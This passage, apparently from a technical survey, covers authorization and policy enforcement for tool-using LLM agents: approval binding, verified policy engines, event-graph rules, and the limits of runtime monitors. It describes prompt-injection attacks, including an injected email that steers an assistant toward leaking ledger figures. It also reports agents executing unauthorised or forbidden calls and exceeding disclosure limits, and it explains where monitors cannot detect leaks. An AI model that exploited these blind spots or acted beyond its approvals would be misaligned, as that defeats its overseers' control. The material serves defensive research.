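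| Eligibility | The run that asked for the payment | Nobody has cancelled it |

Let x be the current state together with the exact effect, and C the set of possible justifications. The payment may go ahead only if

there is a J in C such that Valid(x, J),

where Valid requires J to pass every test that the policy demands. The same J has to pass them all. Suppose the clerk approves a payment when the register entry is at version 7. A colleague then adds a note about a faulty delivery, which creates version 8. The clerk reads the note, approves the payment again and later withdraws this second approval, but forgets the first. A system that tests each item separately finds an approval in force (the first) and a premise with the current version (from the second). It pays, although no approval in force takes the note into account. Commit-time authorization refuses, because the two items belong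 to different justifications. Santos-Grueiro constructed a case of this kind, and none of the 17 advisories contains one.

In one implementation, a monitor called CommitGate makes a first check before the tool runs. The sink, which is the component that makes the effect permanent, then holds a lock while it repeats the check and writes the change in one indivisible step.

One lock can't cover two separate services, such as an approval service and a payment service. Instead, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact effect, and the sink uses it up in the same transaction as the write. If the clerk withdraws her approval after the service issues the reservation, the payment can still go out until the reservation expires. If the reservation is valid for a time τ and each clock is within ε of a common time, this can happen up to τ + 2ε after issue.

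Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that if no write bypasses the sink and every commit is one indivisible step, then every committed effect had a valid justification when it was committed. For the company to rely on this, its policy must also list every fact that matters, and the services must report those facts accurately. The proof covers a model of the system, not the Python services that implement it.

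An experiment with separate approval and ticket services shows why the indivisible step matters. In each run the approval disappeared while the ticket stayed the same:

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Test of the ticket's version only | Change applied | Change applied |
| Second look at both services, then a separate write | Refused | Change applied |
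| Reservation used up with the write | Refused | Refused |

Instructing a model to watch for changes doesn't reliably stop it from acting on an approval that no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro told five models to act only while the approval and its conditions still held, then changed the approval or one of its conditions during the task. Without notice of the change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 tasks through an unauthorised effect, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 that way. With notice, Claude did so in none and GPT in one. The models' tools couldn't reveal some of the unannounced changes, so no model could have avoided every violation. In real use, an approval can also become invalid after the model last checks it.

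CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. False refusals are a more serious problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its write advanced the version on which the other 15 depended. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the facts that govern the action instead of the version number. In its example, an audit note and a failed validation both advance the version of a data snapshot, but only the failed validation makes the snapshot unsafe to use. The company could likewise test the account number and the supplier's status, and ignore a corrected phone number. Somebody then has to know which facts matter, because if one is left out, it could change after approval and the action would still go ahead.

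### Pauses that hold back only part of a run

Agent frameworks offer functions for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run, and a developer might expect these to stop the run's effects. For *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested that expectation in six open-source frameworks, using small programs without a language model:

| Expectation | Frameworks in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Effects wait while a person decides on an approval | 5 of 5 |
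| Nothing happens twice when the run resumes | 2 of 5 |
| No effect follows a cancellation | 6 of 6, for at least one way of running tools |
| No effect follows a reported timeout | 3 of 6 |

The sixth framework reviews actions only after they have happened, so it has no pause to test. In the other five, the pause stopped one branch of the run while effects on parallel branches went ahead. The clerk could reject a payment and find that the assistant had already told the supplier to expect it. Khan describes this as a mismatch between what the functions imply and what they do, and leaves the maintainers to decide which cases are bugs.

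In the invoice assistant, complete mediation still holds if the policy required no approval for the email. If the parallel action was itself a payment, gating has failed. Agentproof's graph search would find a separate branch that reaches pay_invoice without an approval, but it can't distinguish several tool calls that a model makes in one turn.

In live tests on three tasks chosen to provoke the failure, four models produced it in 215 of 1,200 runs. On an independent customer-service benchmark, models mostly took consequential steps one at a time. The failure may therefore be rare in ordinary use, but that depends on how the models tend to behave, because the frameworks do nothing to prevent it.

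### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every effect must consult. A short wrapper around each tool submits the effect, identified by its run and a key, and acts only if the gate answers "release". For each submission, the gate goes through these rules in order:

1. Refuse the effect if someone has cancelled the run.
2. Refuse it if the gate has released the same effect before.
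3. Refuse it if a person has rejected it.
4. Hold it if it needs approval.
5. Release it.

If a person approves a held effect, the gate releases it unless someone has cancelled the run in the meantime. The fence around a cancelled run also blocks submissions from tools that keep working after the cancellation.

The theorem assumes that every operation acts on the outside world only after receiving a release for its run and key. Under this assumption, no effect that needs approval precedes the decision, no rejected effect happens, the gate releases no effect twice, and it releases nothing from a cancelled run. The assumption is complete mediation itself, which the wrappers or network and file restrictions in the kernel have to enforce.

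The harder part is showing that the gate's guarantees hold when requests arrive simultaneously. Khan proved them for a model that handles one request at a time, then had a model checker search about 75 million states of a small concurrent version, which found no violations. Another proof extends the central invariants to any number of runs and effects. All three results concern a model of the gate. To connect it with the real program, written in Rust, he ran both on the same 12 million random operations, and their results never differed. With 95% confidence, they would differ on fewer than one in four million operations drawn the same way. This is strong evidence that the program matches the model, but not a proof. The checking also exposed two bugs, one of which could release a held effect twice.

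In the 1,200 live runs, no effect got past the gate during a pause. In 20 customer-service tasks, the gate did not refuse any legitimate writes and added about a millisecond to each one.

SoundGate doesn't by itself bind an approval to the arguments. If the key is "pay invoice 117", the clerk's approval of €1,200 would also release a payment of €9,800 submitted under that key. The company can build the key from a hash of the arguments, so that a changed amount counts as a new effect. But two intended instalments of €600 in the same run would then share a key, and the gate would refuse the second unless the key also included the instalment number. The gate also can't recall an effect after releasing it, so a short gap remains between the release and the bank's action.

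### When the bank's answer gets lost

Suppose the payment service sends the €1,200 and the connection breaks before the bank replies. If the service retries, it may pay twice. If it instead reports a failure and asks the clerk for a new approval, the delayed payment and its replacement may both go through, each with a valid approval.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) keeps the original approval reserved until the outcome is known. The service can ask the provider for the result, or repeat the identical request under an *idempotency key*, a label that tells the provider to treat repeats as one request. It may issue a replacement only if there is proof that the first request had no effect and a block prevents that request from arriving later. If the provider supports neither safe repeats nor a commit in one transaction, the approval stays reserved and the system doesn't retry automatically.

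Tong and colleagues tested this against outside services, including the payment provider Stripe. In 80 test sequences with replacements, simultaneous requests or crashes, no effect occurred twice. The guarantee still depends on the provider following its stated rules. Cancelling an approval after the service has submitted the request also doesn't recall the payment.

### What the approval has to contain

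Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point to a precedent in European payment law, under which the code that confirms a remote payment is valid only for the amount and payee the payer saw. They audited ten agent runtimes and found that few approvals are this specific. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, three passed, one passed in part and four allowed the action to be changed after approval.

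For pay_invoice, the approval should contain at least six things:

| Field | Value for the paper supplier | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The clerk, and the assistant and run acting for her | Another agent or run using her approval |
| Tool version | A hash of the code and schema of pay_invoice | An updated tool using an approval given for the old one |
| Exact arguments | €1,200, the full account number and invoice 117 | A different amount, account or invoice |
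| Resource identity | The supplier's register entry at version 7, and a hash of the invoice file | A changed entry or a swapped file |
| Expiry | 11:00 today | A forgotten approval taking effect next week |
| Single use | A random number that the payment service records as used | A second payment |

The harness puts these fields into one standard form and computes a digest d, and the clerk's device signs d. Before paying, the payment service recomputes d from the stored request and the current tool and register versions. It pays only if the two digests match, the time is before 11:00, and nobody has withdrawn or used the approval. It marks the approval as used and records the payment order in one transaction, then sends the order to the bank with an idempotency key. If the clerk wants the money to leave on Friday, the approval has to last until then, and the service has to run these checks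 that day.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, that works in much the same way, although its approvals don't include the tool's version. ASU executes the call it stored when it asked for approval, so the agent can't substitute another one afterwards. They used the protocol checker Tamarin to prove that ASU executes an approved action at most once, and that the user herself approved that exact action. The second result assumes that the user decides from the gateway's description and not the agent's, that only she can register her device, and that the approval page shows the same action that the device signs. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

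The first assumption matters in practice. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's account of its action, and 98% when they read a card that the gateway had generated from the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the card, mostly because the test data contained obvious placeholder text. Nobody has tested how well human approvers do with these cards.

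Exact approvals also make an agent less useful. In Tong and colleagues' tests, the strictest form lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 35 to 44 percentage points. The company could let an approval cover any payment reference up to a length limit, but the amount and account number should stay fixed.

A matching digest shows that the payment service is about to act on the request the clerk approved, but it can't show what the bank does next.

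## What verified policy engines prove and what a per-call check cannot decide

ScopeGate once let through a payment of NaN because of one faulty comparison, even though every call went through the check. A machine-checked proof can rule out such mistakes in the policy engine, the program that decides whether to allow each call. LLMbda's interpreter and SoundGate's core both have such proofs. Two other systems from 2026 apply the same method to general policies, and a third offers a similar guarantee without a machine-checked proof.

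*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests each call against rules written in Lean. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses Lean for permissions that run out with use. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which applies its rules to a graph of the events that may have influenced each action.

| Engine | Guarantee | Basis | Main assumptions |
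|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD | Every call that the engine allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning | Lean proof about the decision procedure | The evidence about accounts and orders is accurate, and every consequential call reaches the engine |
| Agenra | Every admitted call has quota left on both the user's and the application's permission lists, and its arguments have the declared origins | Lean proofs about the deployed core, plus some proofs on paper | Python forwards calls correctly, the declarations about data sources are true, and tools have only their declared effects |
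| FORGE | No action runs if the policy derives a denial for it | Argument from the design | The engine intercepts every relevant action, and the recorded facts are faithful |

### Refusing calls that nobody has modelled

A LEANGUARD policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. The engine allows a call exactly when

(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error).

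The last condition makes the engine fail closed. If a rule forbids changing a shipped order and the order's status is missing, LEANGUARD records an error and refuses the change. An engine that treated the missing status as "not shipped" would allow it. Rules can also refer to earlier events, so a policy can require an approval before each payment.

Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every policy and every history, the engine's answer agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so individual calls don't need new proofs. The proof can't show that the rules express what the company wants. For the tests on τ²-bench, a language model drafted 45 rules from the benchmark's written policies, and people corrected the draft. If both the model and the reviewers missed a requirement, the engine doesn't enforce it.

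On τ²-bench, agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade when they had no guard, and none with LEANGUARD, as the theorem predicts. With LEANGUARD, they completed 70.9% of tasks when each refusal included which rule had failed, compared with 72.7% without a guard.

The team also used DTap, a benchmark of prompt injections in fields such as telecoms, travel and finance. The table counts the calls that LEANGUARD stopped, by reason:

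| Reason | τ²-bench | DTap, ordinary tasks | DTap, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown tool or malformed arguments | 551 | 3,684 | 14,207 |
| Wrong current state, such as a flight that has already left | 157 | 1,994 | 949 |
| Missing earlier step | 411 | 1,933 | 2,545 |
| No authority or no valid approval | 572 | 9,431 | 14,688 |
| Forbidden by the policy in any case | 313 | 347 | 1,254 |
| Effect not fully modelled | 0 | 2,310 | 3,187 |
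| Technical fault | 72 | 77 | 311 |
| All stopped calls | 1,702 | 15,291 | 24,461 |

A call can fail for several reasons, so the rows add up to more than the totals. The DTap columns leave out the medical tasks, where LEANGUARD blocked agents from registering patients and most later calls then failed too.

Each DTap tool has a reviewed contract that describes its effects. The row for effects not fully modelled covers calls that LEANGUARD refuses because its engine can't determine from the contract what they would do. It refused 5,792 such calls, including those in the medical tasks. Almost half were general shell commands, and others included market orders without a price. The same rule would block an unconfined run_python.

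On DTap, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the test set-up gave agents permission to read records but not to change anything. Agents solved 1,918 ordinary tasks without the guard that they failed with it, and only 103 of these failures began with missing or unusable information. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

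In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed anything, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The harm was in the agent's reply, which might misstate a bill or ask the customer for card details under a false pretext. A check on tool calls doesn't cover the reply, so a company that counts false statements to customers as consequential needs to check replies too.

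Lean can also search for a permitted call close to the refused one. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values. For 88 of them, the search found an allowed alternative and a proof that the policy permits it. The search usually took about two milliseconds. Most of the alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these alternatives, so the test doesn't show whether suggesting them would help.

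### Permissions that run out

Agenra keeps two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and each permission has a quota. Before a tool runs, the Lean core counts every effect of the call against the quotas in both lists. It doesn't restore the quotas if the tool fails, so an assistant with permission for one payment can't pay again if it doesn't receive the bank's reply.

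The core scans each list in order and deducts each call from the first permission that fits and still has quota. Widening one permission can therefore block a call that the policy used to allow. Suppose the invoice assistant may pay two suppliers once each, and the list has one payment to the paper supplier followed by one payment to the printer. The assistant can pay the printer and then the paper supplier. If a developer widens the first permission to cover either supplier, paying the printer uses up that permission, and the assistant can no longer pay the paper supplier. It can instead pay the printer a second time.

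A policy change needs two checks, one for whether it allows anything forbidden and one for whether existing workflows still work. Shivakumar and colleagues prove conditions under which a change preserves every existing workflow. They wrote 51 changes to test these conditions, and Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Because the team wrote the changes, the result doesn't show how often real changes would pass. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising a quota from one sent report to two preserves every existing workflow but permits a second report.

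In tests with fixed attacks, the model Qwen sent a confidential report in 15 of 20 runs without a guard and in none with Agenra. A guard the team wrote by hand did equally well, so the proofs made no measurable difference in this test. But the proofs also cover call sequences that nobody tested.

Replaying the recorded calls showed that the policy allowed five messages whose text was public but had not come from the step that prepares the report for release. The core had applied the policy correctly, but the policy had no rule about where the text had to come from. The hand-written guard would have refused all five messages, and Agenra refused them too once the team added the rule.

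### A rule over a graph of events

FORGE policies use Datalog, a language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. The engine records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to answer a supplier's email, which contains an injected request for ledger figures:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on |
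|---|---|---|
| v1 | The clerk makes her request | nothing |
| v2 | The assistant calls read_email | v1 |
| v3 | The email arrives, with the injected request | v2 |
| v4 | The assistant opens the ledger with run_python | v1, v3 |
| v5 | The ledger figures come back | v4 |
| v6 | The assistant tries to email the supplier | v1, v3, v5 |

A policy from the FORGE paper, adapted to this case, has five rules:

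```
Tainted(x) :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Secret(x)  :- LedgerData(x).
Secret(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)    :- SendsOutside(x), Tainted(x), Secret(x).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The engine starts with the facts Untrusted(v3), LedgerData(v5) and SendsOutside(v6). The first rule taints v3. The second rule then taints v4, which depends on v3, followed by v5 and v6. The third and fourth rules make v5 and v6 secret. All three conditions of the last rule hold for v6, so the engine derives Deny(v6) and the email doesn't go out. The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so they can follow a chain of any length. The process always ends because the graph has finitely many events.

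This policy is weaker than the company's second rule because it allows ledger figures to leave if no untrusted text was involved. Removing Tainted(x) from the last line gives the stricter rule.

The engine's answer also depends on the recorded links. Suppose run_python saved the ledger total to a file, a later script read the file, and the recording omitted the connection. The engine couldn't derive that the email was secret, and Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. The engine therefore wouldn't deny the email, and a deployment that allows actions by default would send it. If the policy instead requires a recorded approval, a missing link makes the engine refuse, because it can't find the approval. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for listing what to permit applies here too.

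Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Policy | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES labels, enforced by FORGE | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

FORGE's own policy checks whether the user requested the effect and where its target came from. It can therefore allow some actions that the FIDES policy forbids once the agent has read untrusted text. AgentDojo counts some attempts as successful attacks even if the engine blocked them. Without those blocked attempts, the last two attack success rates fall to 0.3% and 0.2%, and the remaining successful attacks are in the agent's final reply, which this deployment didn't check. A decision typically took less than a millisecond on τ²-bench.

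FORGE intercepts calls by wrapping the functions that common agent frameworks use to run tools and that common libraries use to send web requests. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses these wrappers, and Palumbo and colleagues make no guarantee about such code.

### Why coverage remains an assumption

All three engines judge a call c by its declared effects, Decl(c). As with any effect summary, their guarantees extend to its real effects, Eff(c), only if

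Eff(c) ⊆ Decl(c).

A proof about the policy engine alone can't show that a tool does only what it declares. Two tools can have the same name, arguments and declared effect, yet one deletes a single file while the other also deletes a backup. The engine receives the same information about both, so any theorem about its decisions holds for both and can't imply that the backup is safe.

Shivakumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a tool that processes several deletions at once. When they declared fewer effects than the tool had, the core allowed an undeclared deletion. LEANGUARD's refusals protect against tools that reviewers know they don't fully understand, but not against a contract that looks complete and is wrong, such as one for make_report that omits the usage log.

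The same argument applies to gating. The engine's proof starts when a call arrives, so it can't rule out a script that pays the bank without calling the engine.

### What cheaper proofs change

Machine-checked proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, as AI systems learned to write long formal proofs. A company can now reasonably ask for proofs of code that is still trusted without proof in these projects, including the Python that translates policies and forwards calls in Agenra and the adapters that collect evidence about customers and orders in LEANGUARD. A larger trusted computing base is also less of a problem than it was for Anderson, who had to keep the security mechanism small enough for people to analyse.

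When proofs take less work, they can also replace some assumptions about local tools. An attempt to prove from make_report's source code that the tool writes only to the report would fail at the line that adds the ledger total to the log. Any proof about the tool would still rely on descriptions of the libraries and operating system it uses.

Cheaper proofs don't help with the remote accounting service, whose code the company doesn't have, or with deciding which effects belong on the list.

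### Trusted values that nobody asked for

A decision can be wrong even when coverage, gating, labelling and binding all hold. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier, but the model picks the printer's account from the supplier register. The account number is trusted and correctly labelled, so a policy that checks only where the number came from allows the payment.

Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such values trusted but unauthorized. Their remedy, INTENTFLOW, turns the user's request into an *intent contract*, a list of the recipients, files and other targets that she authorised. An argument that determines whom or what a call reaches must then pass two tests:

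safe(v) ⇔ (the contract or the request authorises v) ∧ (the policy accepts v's origin).

They tested this on 50 attacks whose wrong values all came from trusted company material, and on 50 ordinary tasks:

| Method | Attacks carried out (of 50) | Ordinary tasks lost (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin only | 50 | 0 |
| Allowlist modelled on Progent, an earlier defence | 39 | 4 |
| INTENTFLOW without its registry of endpoints | 11 | 0 |
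| Intent only | 2 | 0 |
| Check modelled on CaMeL | 0 | 16 |
| INTENTFLOW | 0 | 0 |

The check modelled on CaMeL required every value to appear word for word in the request, so it rejected tasks that referred to a person or a service by another name. INTENTFLOW avoids this with a directory that translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. The rows for Progent and CaMeL describe simplified versions that the team wrote, so they provide little evidence about the original systems.

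INTENTFLOW rejects more ordinary tasks when names are harder to resolve. In a separate test, it rejected 16 of 30 requests that named a web service or database. Asking the user about unclear cases reduced the rejections to two, assuming the user always answered correctly.

The benchmark supplied correct intent contracts, so these results don't measure how well a model would write them. The results also rely on a developer declaring which arguments determine a call's target. When the software had to infer this for unfamiliar tools, it missed about a quarter of these arguments, and INTENTFLOW would skip its strict test for the ones it missed. The invoice assistant doesn't need to infer the clerk's intent for payments because she approves the exact account and amount, but she still has to notice that the account belongs to the printer.

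### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by any monitor that judges each run on its own, however well it understands the user. Schneider's result that such monitors can enforce only safety properties follows from how they work. Let S be the set of all runs that a system can produce. A policy P that such a monitor enforces must have the form

P(S) ⇔ p(σ) holds for every run σ in S,

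where p is a test of a single run. The monitor decides from what has happened so far. If it rejects the beginning of a run, it must therefore reject every continuation, and it must do so after finitely many steps. Together these conditions define a safety property, such as the clerk's approval rule. "The company eventually pays every approved invoice" isn't one, since a payment that hasn't happened yet could still follow.

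Schneider's result also assumes complete mediation, as the slides in *Science of Security Historical Perspective* state. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, so a safety property isn't automatically enforceable. For example, if the accounting service makes a payment by itself and reports it afterwards, the monitor can record the violation but can't stop it.

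Checking each action separately can fail even for safety properties. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total, which required remembering only the current run, prevented this completely and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

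### A leak that shows only when two runs are compared

A purpose restriction limits what information an agent may use for a given purpose. Pandey and colleagues show that some such restrictions need more than a memory. In their smallest example, a scheduling assistant may use the times when its user is free, but not the reasons why she is busy at other times:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
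| Reason another slot is busy | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

Both runs read the calendar, summarise it and propose a time, and the policy check allows each step. Both offer a slot that is free. Only comparing the runs suggests a leak, because the permitted information was the same in both but the offers differed. Someone who knew the pattern could tell from an offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview.

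For a run t, let x(t) be the request and other public inputs, D(t) the information that the purpose allows the assistant to use, and o(t) what it discloses. The restriction is that for all runs t and t′ in S,

if x(t) = x(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then o(t) = o(t′).

This restriction is a *hyperproperty*, Clarkson and Schneider's term for a condition on a whole set of runs. They introduced the concept because rules about information flow often can't be expressed as a test of each run on its own. Every violation here involves two runs, so the restriction is called a 2-safety property.

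Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this restriction. If the monitor objected to run B, it would raise a false alarm on an assistant that always offers slot 11, because that assistant also produces run B and its offers reveal nothing about the reasons. The same argument works for every other run, so the monitor can never object. The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides, so a more capable language model wouldn't help.

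Nine language models saw the steps of the example one at a time. Eight never objected in 30 trials each, and the ninth objected about as rarely as it did to harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight recognised the problem in every trial and one recognised it in 17 of 30.

The two-run definition is too strict for agents that choose at random. An assistant that picks between free slots by tossing a coin will sometimes offer different slots in two runs, even though it reveals nothing. For such agents, the definition has to require that the probability of each offer doesn't depend on the reasons. Two different offers are only weak evidence of a leak, and no finite number of runs can determine for every possible agent whether it leaks.

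The theorem also doesn't show that real agents leak this way. In 80 runs of a similar scheduling task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of it. An early analysis wrongly reported a leak because its script counted a word that differed between the two conditions, although the assistant had offered the same slots in both.

### Limiting what the monitor cannot detect

The simplest protection is to keep the reasons away from the part of the agent that writes the proposal. The harness can extract the free slots with ordinary code and give only those to the model in a fresh conversation. The proposal then can't depend on the reasons, so no monitor has to check it for leaks. But the agent also can't use the reasons for legitimate purposes.

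Static noninterference can prove such an arrangement because it covers every run of a program. One way to prove noninterference is to put two copies of the program side by side, give them the same permitted inputs and different secrets, and show that their outputs never differ. This *self-composition* turns a question about two runs of one program into an ordinary safety question about a larger program. Pandey and colleagues use it to search small models of agents for pairs like runs A and B. The method can't analyse what happens inside a large language model, so the proof has to show that no secret reaches the model, as LLMbda does with labelled conversations.

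If the task needs the secret, the company can set a declassification budget, which limits how much the agent may reveal. The monitor adds up the bits that each message can carry, including the option of sending nothing in the count, and refuses further messages once the total reaches the limit. It has to store this total between runs. A limit on FIDES's typed answers would require the same count. The monitor will sometimes refuse messages from an agent that never used the secret, which is a false alarm in the theorem's sense.

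Budgets must be small to be useful. If the invoice assistant always proposes one of four payment dates, five proposals can carry ten bits, enough to place a bank balance known to be below €131,072 within a €128 range.
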